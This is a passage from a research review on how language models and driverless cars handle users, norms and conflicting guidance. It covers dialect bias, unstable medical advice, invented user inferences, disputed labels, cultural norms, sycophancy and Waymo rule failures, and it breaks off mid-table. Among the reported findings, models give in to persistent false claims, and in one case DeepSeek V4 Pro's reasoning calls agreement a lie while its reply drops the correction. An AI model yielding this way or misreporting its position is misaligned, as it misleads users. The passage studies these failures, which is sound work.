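A shortage of training data probably contributes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, and that quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. The models that rate responses during training also tend to give it lower scores.

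A newer study found that the bias grows when a model compares two texts directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets that express the same intent in the two dialects. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The effect size for a trait is

d = mean difference between paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences.

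When the models rated each tweet separately, they all scored the Standard American English versions as more articulate, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between about 0.59 and 0.69. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For determination, the effect was below 0.2. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps generally widened, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. An employer who has a model rank applicants against each other may therefore get more biased results than tests of single texts would suggest.

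An average difference can hide changes that cancel out. If a model rates half the tweets one point higher in one dialect and the other half one point lower, d is zero even though every rating differs between dialects. In separate ratings, Llama's d was below 0.5 for nine of the twelve traits, but Llama had the largest absolute gaps between paired ratings. Much of its response to dialect therefore had no consistent direction.

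When the prompt named the dialects, side-by-side ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini became even more biased. The explicit labels in the earlier finding named a race rather than a dialect, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

Part of the gap may come from how the tweets were written. The African American English versions were real tweets, while paid annotators wrote the Standard American ones, probably with more care. That may partly explain why the Standard American versions were rated more articulate or sophisticated, but it explains the differences in rated intelligence and laziness less well. The side-by-side test also gives a model two texts with the same meaning, so little except style could lead it to rate them differently. Ratings from people would have helped show how much of the effect is specific to models.

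### Patients' messages

Medical advice can be held to a firmer standard than ratings of character, because it should depend on the patient's condition. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 cases, some of which were cancer cases written by GPT-4 and the rest health questions from Reddit. They altered each case in nine ways meant to preserve its medical content. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model, Llama 3 8B, then classified all the answers, including its own, by whether they advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral.

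A model may change its advice even when it receives the same message twice. The researchers therefore measured how much more often the advice changed when the message was altered than when it was repeated. The table gives these increases, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. The last column counts only cases in which a model switched to home care when the patient needed more.

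| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Extra spaces and changes of case are the cleanest tests, because they add no medical information. Colorful language had the largest effect, but a more dramatic description of pain may also suggest that the pain is worse. Llama 3 8B also rewrote these messages, so its mistakes could affect the results at several stages.

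Models wrongly withheld care more often, but their overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become less common. The alterations affected women more than men. Most alterations made models more likely to advise women against seeing a clinician, even when they needed to see one. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women. Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

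In a separate test of diagnosis on 1,333 cases, every alteration lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. This result is harder to interpret because very different alterations had nearly the same effect, even in conversations where an AI played the patient and presumably described the altered case in its own words. Something common to all the altered versions may have caused part of the loss.

### Do doctors react in the same way?

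In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later checked whether physicians change their advice too. They collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. They treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the right answer. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched this answer 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%, although the physicians had an advantage because their own votes helped form the majority.

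Making the language more colorful lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points under any alteration.

Some of the rewritten messages might have justified different advice, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy after edits to gender and tone.

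| Rater | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians are steady in this table mostly because of how the researchers chose the cases. The models' losses, which are modest for GPT-4o and Llama but large for Qwen and DeepSeek, are more informative. All five models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results do not show how large the effect is now.

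Altered messages led models to recommend too little care in the earlier medical study, but increased their tendency to recommend too much in the later one. Together, the studies are better evidence that models' advice is unstable than that rewording pushes it in a particular direction.

### When should the speaker matter?

Both studies left out conditions tied to sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related collection of altered medical cases, also excludes any mention of menstruation or pregnancy. In the excluded cases, changing the patient's gender can change the right answer, and a selectively robust system should change its answer too.

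Let z describe the speaker and x everything else about the request. The speaker's identity is irrelevant if

P(y|x, z) = P(y|x)

for every possible speaker, where y is the right response. This holds for a sum or a proof. It fails when a pregnant woman asks whether a medicine is safe, or when someone on the marketplace asks for an address, because the buyer should give it to the delivery team but not to the marketing team.

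A speaker's identity often matters only as evidence of something else. Suppose a symptom signals an urgent condition in 6% of patients over 60 and 0.5% of those under 30, and a visit to the doctor is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 2%. If a model has only the symptom and the patient's age, it should send the older patient to a doctor and tell the younger one to wait. If both patients mention a test that has ruled the condition out, their ages should no longer affect the advice about it. A model that still sends only the older patient is relying on a generalization about age despite having better evidence about the individual.

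Tone is harder to classify. Frightened language may reflect worse symptoms or just an anxious patient, which is why the comparison with physicians is useful. Tone can also change how to answer without changing what to recommend. A good doctor may spend more time reassuring an anxious patient but will order the same test.

A model isn't always justified in using a statistical link between a group and an outcome. For example, if speakers of a dialect had lower average employment because employers discriminated against them, a model that rated them lower for their dialect would repeat the discrimination. An applicant's skills and experience are better evidence than dialect of whether they can do the job.

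### Guessing who the speaker is

Users seldom describe themselves in full, so a model that tailors its answers has to guess the rest. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how often models assume more than users have told them. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users who each reveal three facts, typically a job and one or two hobbies. Twelve models completed six personal tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile.

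Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into restated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions. A person checked 400 of these claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim had enough support. Stereotypes and inventions made up 35.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's claims, the lowest share of any model, and 48.7% of Qwen3-8B's, the highest. GPT-5.5's share was 38.5%. On average, inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes.

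The share of unsupported claims depended heavily on the task. It was 57.8% when models had to describe the user's apartment, but nobody could describe an unseen apartment from three facts, so this figure partly measures willingness to comply with an impossible request. The gift task is a fairer test, because a hobby is a sound basis for choosing a present, and 27.0% of claims were still unsupported.

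The models were much more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about a user and link each inference to evidence. The judge then rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items. As when models predicted Rock but failed to play Paper, the models did not reliably use what they knew when the task changed.

The models' checks of their own work were a poor guide to which model was most reliable. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, although the judge gave it the highest rate of unsupported claims. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 43.1% that way. Across the twelve models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, but the sample is too small to be sure of the pattern.

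Unsupported guesses about a user can do lasting harm if an assistant stores them and relies on them in later answers. In a pilot with two fictional users, the average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. Some growth was inevitable because the models had instructions to keep earlier entries. However, Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept an entry saying that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

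## What do models do when people or norms conflict?

A model that knows exactly who its user is may still face people who want different things from it or tell it different things. Suppose a user is buying wine to take to dinner with her partner's parents, who live in another country. Her family would expect wine but his parents may dislike it, so the norms of two groups conflict. She may be certain that the shop closes at nine when its website lists eight, so her view conflicts with the evidence. The wine merchant recommends an expensive bottle and a friend a cheap one, but only the merchant profits from the sale, so her sources have different motives.

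A good assistant would find out about the parents' customs, correct the user about the closing time and give the merchant's advice less weight. One that simply sided with her would bring the wrong gift or arrive at a closed shop.

### Scoring answers that people dispute

Tests of social judgment usually have one official answer per item, known as the gold label. When annotators disagree, it is normally the answer that most of them chose. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain message rude and 40% would not. The gold label is "rude", and majority-vote scoring checks only whether a system's likeliest answer matches it. Another method compares the whole distribution, for example by the distance

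Δ = |p_people − p_system|,

where p_people is the share of people who say "rude" and p_system is the probability that the system gives to "rude".

| System's probability of "rude" | Majority-vote score | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right | 0.40 |
| 60% | Right | 0 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.15 |

Majority-vote scoring gives the same mark to a system that assigns 100% probability to the majority's label for a message and one that matches the split in people's judgments exactly. It marks a system that assigns 45% as wrong, even though 45% is much closer to the actual split than 100%.

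The gold label also depends on who annotated the message. If five randomly chosen people vote on it, there is a 32% chance that the majority will say "not rude".

Majority labels can also make a system seem to agree with people more than it does. A system that always labels messages like this one "rude" matches the true majority every time, but matches a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports this effect with real annotators. Language models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders.

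A system can predict the right amount of disagreement but get its direction wrong, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes. If 20% of people say "rude" and the system predicts 80%, a measure of only the amount of disagreement will miss the error, because both splits are 80 to 20.

A 60/40 split can also arise in two ways. Everyone in one group may find the message rude while nobody in another does, or both groups may be split 60/40. Knowing a person's group tells us their answer in the first case but doesn't help in the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, therefore had one task on predicting the distribution of labels and another on predicting each annotator's own label. Group differences affect judgments of politeness. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites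 evidence that annotators' backgrounds influence their labels, which suggests that much disagreement reflects real differences in perception rather than carelessness.

Leaving out disputed items can change which model looks best. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz and Agustoslu (2026) tested the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL model families on classifying social media content. The larger models tended to do best where annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed.

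### Moral verdicts

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, scored models by distance on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the stories to make them harder to recognize and asked each model for as many verdicts per story as people had given, about 32 on average. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, had an average distance of 0.25, and Claude models had 0.28.

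The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided over a story, OpenAI's models were off by about 0.34, often because they settled on one verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. A model that never varied its verdict would be off by about 0.5 on such stories, while tossing a coin would match people's split almost exactly. The models also cited a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

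This method treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people. A model could give the same verdict every time and still be able to report that many people would disagree, so the result does not show that models lack this information. But a user who asks only for a verdict may never learn that the question divides people.

Verdicts can also depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 stories from the same forum and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged an identical story again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories and agreed that all kept the original moral conflict. However,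 the point-of-view versions also dropped the forum's special vocabulary, so some verdicts may have changed because the models stopped applying that forum's standards.

The instructions mattered even more. Two prompts that asked for a verdict in a fixed format but arranged the task differently produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Most of the instability was in ambiguous cases. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made models blame the narrator more.

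### Norms in different countries

Stories from one English-language forum cannot show whether models know how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. Four models then estimated each society's average ratings.

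| Model | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models made societies look far too similar and were poor at identifying which were stricter about a given behavior. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations to only 0.26–0.40. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity.

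Prompts in the local language slightly raised the correlations, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, although participants in both countries had answered the same survey in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest, or second closest, to their own ratings for the United States, but not especially close to Americans' survey answers.

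Most participants were students, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' answers barely improved the fit. Most people would probably also guess the norms of 90 societies badly, but unlike GPT-5, they don't give advice in all of them.

Some norms should not vary across cultures. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could tell universal norms, such as the ban on torture, from those of one culture, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Two annotators labeled 100 of the 3,323 norms from scratch and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

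When models had to classify each norm, GPT-4.1 labeled 70.0% of the universal norms as culture-specific, while no model labeled more than 7.62% of the specific ones as universal. When asked instead about one country at a time, models almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but they linked up to 33% of specific norms to a country other than the official one.

Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the question format, but their counting rule probably explains part of it. They accept only one country for each specific norm, so a model that links the chopstick rule to Japan as well as China would be marked wrong, although Japanese etiquette has the same rule.

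Models that classified norms well did not always give good advice. The six best classifiers were right about more than 97% of norms, but when they judged inaccurate statements about norms, they accepted the error or added a new one 40% to 42% of the time. GPT-5.5 both wrote these statements and marked the replies. Some of the statements attributed a norm to a neighboring country that may share it, so the true rate could be lower.

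### One answer, the local answer or a report of the disagreement

Even a model that knew everyone's norms perfectly would need a policy for using that knowledge. One policy is to give the single answer that the model can best defend. The case for this is strongest when a norm protects someone. If a man asks whether he may hit his wife for disobeying him, how many of his neighbors approve has no bearing on the answer. A single standard also gives the same verdict to any two people who describe the same conduct. But someone has to choose the standard, and results from prompts that don't name a society suggest that if no one does, models may fall back on what they take to be American norms.

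The local answer is better for a user who has to get along with particular people. Whether to bring wine depends on what the parents will think of it, and if Leibo and colleagues are right that many norms are as arbitrary as words, no general principle can settle the question. But a model that gives local answers may follow only the local majority. In a society split 60/40, advice based on the majority's norm will be wrong for 40% of the people a user meets.

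A model could also report the disagreement. Russo and colleagues argue that seeing several viewpoints is especially useful in ambiguous situations, and a report leaves the decision with the user. But the report is useful only if it is accurate, and the surveys suggest that models often misjudge how much people differ. An agent that must either send a message or not send it also cannot act on a 60/40 split. Presenting disagreement about torture as balanced would be worse than giving a single answer.

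These policies often suit different questions. "What will his parents think?" calls for the local answer, while "Is it legal to hit her?" and "Is it right?" may need different answers within the same reply. Test designers have to decide which policy they are testing before scoring replies, because a reply that gives only the local norm may pass under one policy and fail under another.

### When is it reasonable to change an answer?

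A user who disputes a fact presents a different problem, because there is a right answer and the user may know it. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model is right with probability p, and the user, judging independently, is right with probability a. If they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

The model's confidence in its answer after the disagreement is below one-half whenever a is greater than p, so the model should switch if the user is more reliable than it is. A model that is 90% sure and disagrees with a user who is right 70% of the time should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 79%. If it starts out only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 39% and it should switch.

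Repeating a claim adds no evidence. If a model treated each repetition as a new, independent opinion, its confidence would fall from 90% to 79%, then 62%, then 41%, and it would give in the third time the same user made the claim.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions along with a claim favoring a wrong answer. The models followed apparently credible sources more often than they followed users, and did so even more when a source's stated record was better. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, so pleasing the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

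A model can also resist users simply because it rarely changes its answer, even when it should. In a version where half the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the claim, the figures were 27% and 98%.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when users objected (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026). On fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it was also about 50 points less likely to correct its mistakes when shown evidence.

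A single rate of changed answers counts corrections together with new errors. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without one line of objection from the user to measure that line's effect. On arithmetic problems, objections made Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculate, and a fairly confident opposing opinion made it abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

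Models that resist one kind of objection may yield to another. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when given an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when given a mild challenge with no opinion. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, how much opinions swayed a model was almost uncorrelated with how much challenges did. The effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers had varied. That difference is partly justified under the formula, because a model with a low p has more reason to defer.

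*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that nine mostly older models followed helpful hints more often than misleading ones on factual questions, but followed both equally on moral questions. However, before any hint, the models' moral answers matched the official ones only 50.3% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. Models that could not identify the official answer could not have favored hints that pointed toward it, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to moral arguments they understand.

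### Holding a correct answer under pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models keep disagreeing with a user who persists in a false belief. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and chose a new argument each turn, mostly from a list of fallacies. A conversation counted as a collapse when the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth. The table gives the share of 100 conversations that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

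| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Up to 8% of the factual conversations count as collapses because the model never gave the right answer in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, but a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts checked.

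In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply contained no correction. In the cases examined where a model gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and topic. Forgetting cannot explain those cases, but the reasoning does not show why the reply differed from it.

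The model weakened its position after 44.3% of emotional appeals and 20.0% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's answers were already becoming less firm.

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the simulated user was unusually persuasive. When fixed scripts replaced it, DeepSeek's collapse rate after five turns was 20% instead of 50%. Unprompted flattery may also be much rarer than yielding under this kind of pressure. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an automated audit by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better.

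### What models assume users want

Social sycophancy means affirming a user's conduct or feelings too much, for instance when someone asks "Did I do something wrong?" Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, trace it to mistaken assumptions about what users want. They asked models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, to describe what the user was probably looking for. For questions about personal problems and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation".

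A model's description of its assumptions may have nothing to do with how it answers, so Cheng and colleagues tested the connection by changing the assumptions. Models first scored messages from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or that the user is right. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict these scores from a model's internal activity. Each probe gives a direction v in the internal activity h, and the researchers altered that activity while the model wrote its answer:

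h_new = h + αv.

A negative α weakens the assumption and a positive one strengthens it.

In two Llama 3 models, weakening the assumptions that favor sycophancy reduced both emotional validation and vague, indirect advice. Strengthening the assumption that users want information or practical help also reduced validation. The models became only slightly less likely to accept a user's flawed premises, and the effect on factual sycophancy was weak and inconsistent. An automatic measure of answer quality fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered directly against sycophancy. Unexpectedly, steering the models to assume that users wanted objectivity made them more evasive.

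Cheng and colleagues think the assumptions come from training on conversations between people. Participants in their study expected reassurance or emotional support in 94% of cases when a question that implicitly sought validation went to a person, but in 58% when it went to an AI. For questions from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The comparison is imperfect because participants imagined asking the AI themselves, but for questions to a person they judged what someone else wanted. A follow-up that asked what the question's author wanted in both cases again found that participants expected more information and practical help from an AI than from a person.

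Even 54% and 58% are majorities, so a model that expects a user to want comfort will often be right. But it errs when it assumes the same of the remaining users, and when it withholds criticism to comfort someone, because people can often offer both. For example, when asked to be kind and informative about a terrible cake, they tend to choose phrases like "not amazing". In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) found that reasoning models prioritized information over kindness by default, but that instructions to make someone feel good changed the models' behavior more than the same goal changes people's.

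### Discounting interested advice

Models may trust a source even more readily than a user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) found that one note from a "verified source" supporting a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In open models, Kumar could suppress deference to sources with much less effect on agreement with users. But when Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that supported sycophancy, their models also responded less to reliable sources. Deference to sources and agreement with users probably share some, but not all, of their mechanisms.

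A source's reliability depends partly on what it stands to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people account for this. In a counting game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their estimates further toward another player's answer when they had secretly seen it than when the player had offered a number as advice.

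In a second experiment, characters who differed in their closeness to the listener recommended financial, medical or property options, and each received a known payment for doing so. The rational benchmark assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's gain R_L against their own gain R_S:

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S,

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). Suppose a bad product would cost the listener 10 units and earn the speaker 50. For a devoted friend with λ = 0.9, R is −9 + 5 = −4, so the friend is unlikely to recommend it. For an acquaintance with λ = 0.5, R is −5 + 25 = 20, so a recommendation is likely even though the product is bad. The listener should therefore trust the friend's recommendation more, although both earn the same commission.

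Wu and colleagues asked each model how benevolent the speakers were and how attractive the payments were. They put these answers into the benchmark and compared the benchmark's predictions with the model's opinion of each option. They also compared the models' opinions with people's. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | With the rational benchmark | With people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
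| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |

The reasoning models did worse, especially when advising a user rather than receiving the recommendation themselves. All seven models are now old, so this ranking may not hold for current ones.

The results were much worse for real advertising. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B read 300 sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the product names removed, and rated the products. The correlations between their ratings and the benchmark fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. A reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. With the reminder, the ratings generally fitted the benchmark better for the shortest quarter of the messages than for the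 longest quarter, which suggests that other details distracted the models from the speaker's motives.

The fall may exaggerate how much vigilance the models lost. Every YouTube channel had a sponsor, whereas the payments in the earlier experiment varied widely, and a correlation tends to shrink when there is less variation to track. The models had also judged all the earlier speakers in one conversation, which made the differences between speakers obvious, but they judged each advertisement separately. Sponsorship messages can also contain real information about a product, which the benchmark ignores. Mixing sponsored recommendations with unpaid ones for similar products would test more directly whether models discount the paid ones.

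## Do these failures appear in real use?

Nearly all the failures above occurred in tests, many of them with simulated users. Driverless taxis share the road with real police officers, road crews and schoolchildren, and US regulators publish reports of some of their failures. A large randomized trial on medical advice compared chatbots answering alone with members of the public using the same chatbots.

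### When people override the rules of the road

Drivers follow signs, signals and lane markings unless someone with authority overrides them. A police officer can stop traffic at a green light, and a road crew can use cones to close a lane that the map shows as open. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow down across several lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A system that registers only slow cars and a gap beside them would judge overtaking to be legal.

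If the software misses the closure, it faces concept shift, because the correct action on a familiar stretch of road has changed. If it detects the closure, it still has to give that information priority over its other rules.

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed around school buses because of how their software ranked conflicting rules. In most circumstances, US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The failures began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do,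 although the rule about blocking already existed.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. It is unclear from the filing whether engineers wrote the faulty ranking by hand or the system learned it, so the case is stronger evidence of conflict between sensible rules than of overly narrow training data.

A later incident in Austin, Texas, had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" This was the right response to doubt, but the worker wrongly answered no. The car then drove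 past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software to address both, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

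The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280.

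On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), it called them an "imminent hazard" and cited repeated incursions into zones with workers present. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued rides on city streets. The company described the episodes as largely isolated, but according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed.

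Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

### How the average can still be good

Waymo has also published an analysis of 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent.

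Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. It counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. The human rate includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver.

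Like average accuracy, a low average crash rate can hide serious weaknesses in rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a closure or a person directing traffic, and that on those miles people have 20 injury crashes per million and driverless cars have 200. If the cars' rate on all other miles is 0.65, their overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.65 + 0.0001 × 200 = 0.67.

The cars would be ten times as dangerous as people in the rare situations and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Eliminating every crash in those situations would only lower the average from 0.67 to 0.65. These rates for rare situations are invented. The real ones could be much better, but we can't determine them from the published average.

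Crash rates also leave out violations that happen to end safely. The school bus recall and the autumn's closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, so they don't count toward the 0.67. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little information about the roads from which California barred the cars.

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, while human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. Shared software also lets a good fix reach the whole fleet in about two weeks.

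### Medical advice

In the medical trial, the models could give most of the right answers, but the people using them often did not arrive at those answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 UK adults, led by the University of Oxford. Each participant worked through one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

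The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
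|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

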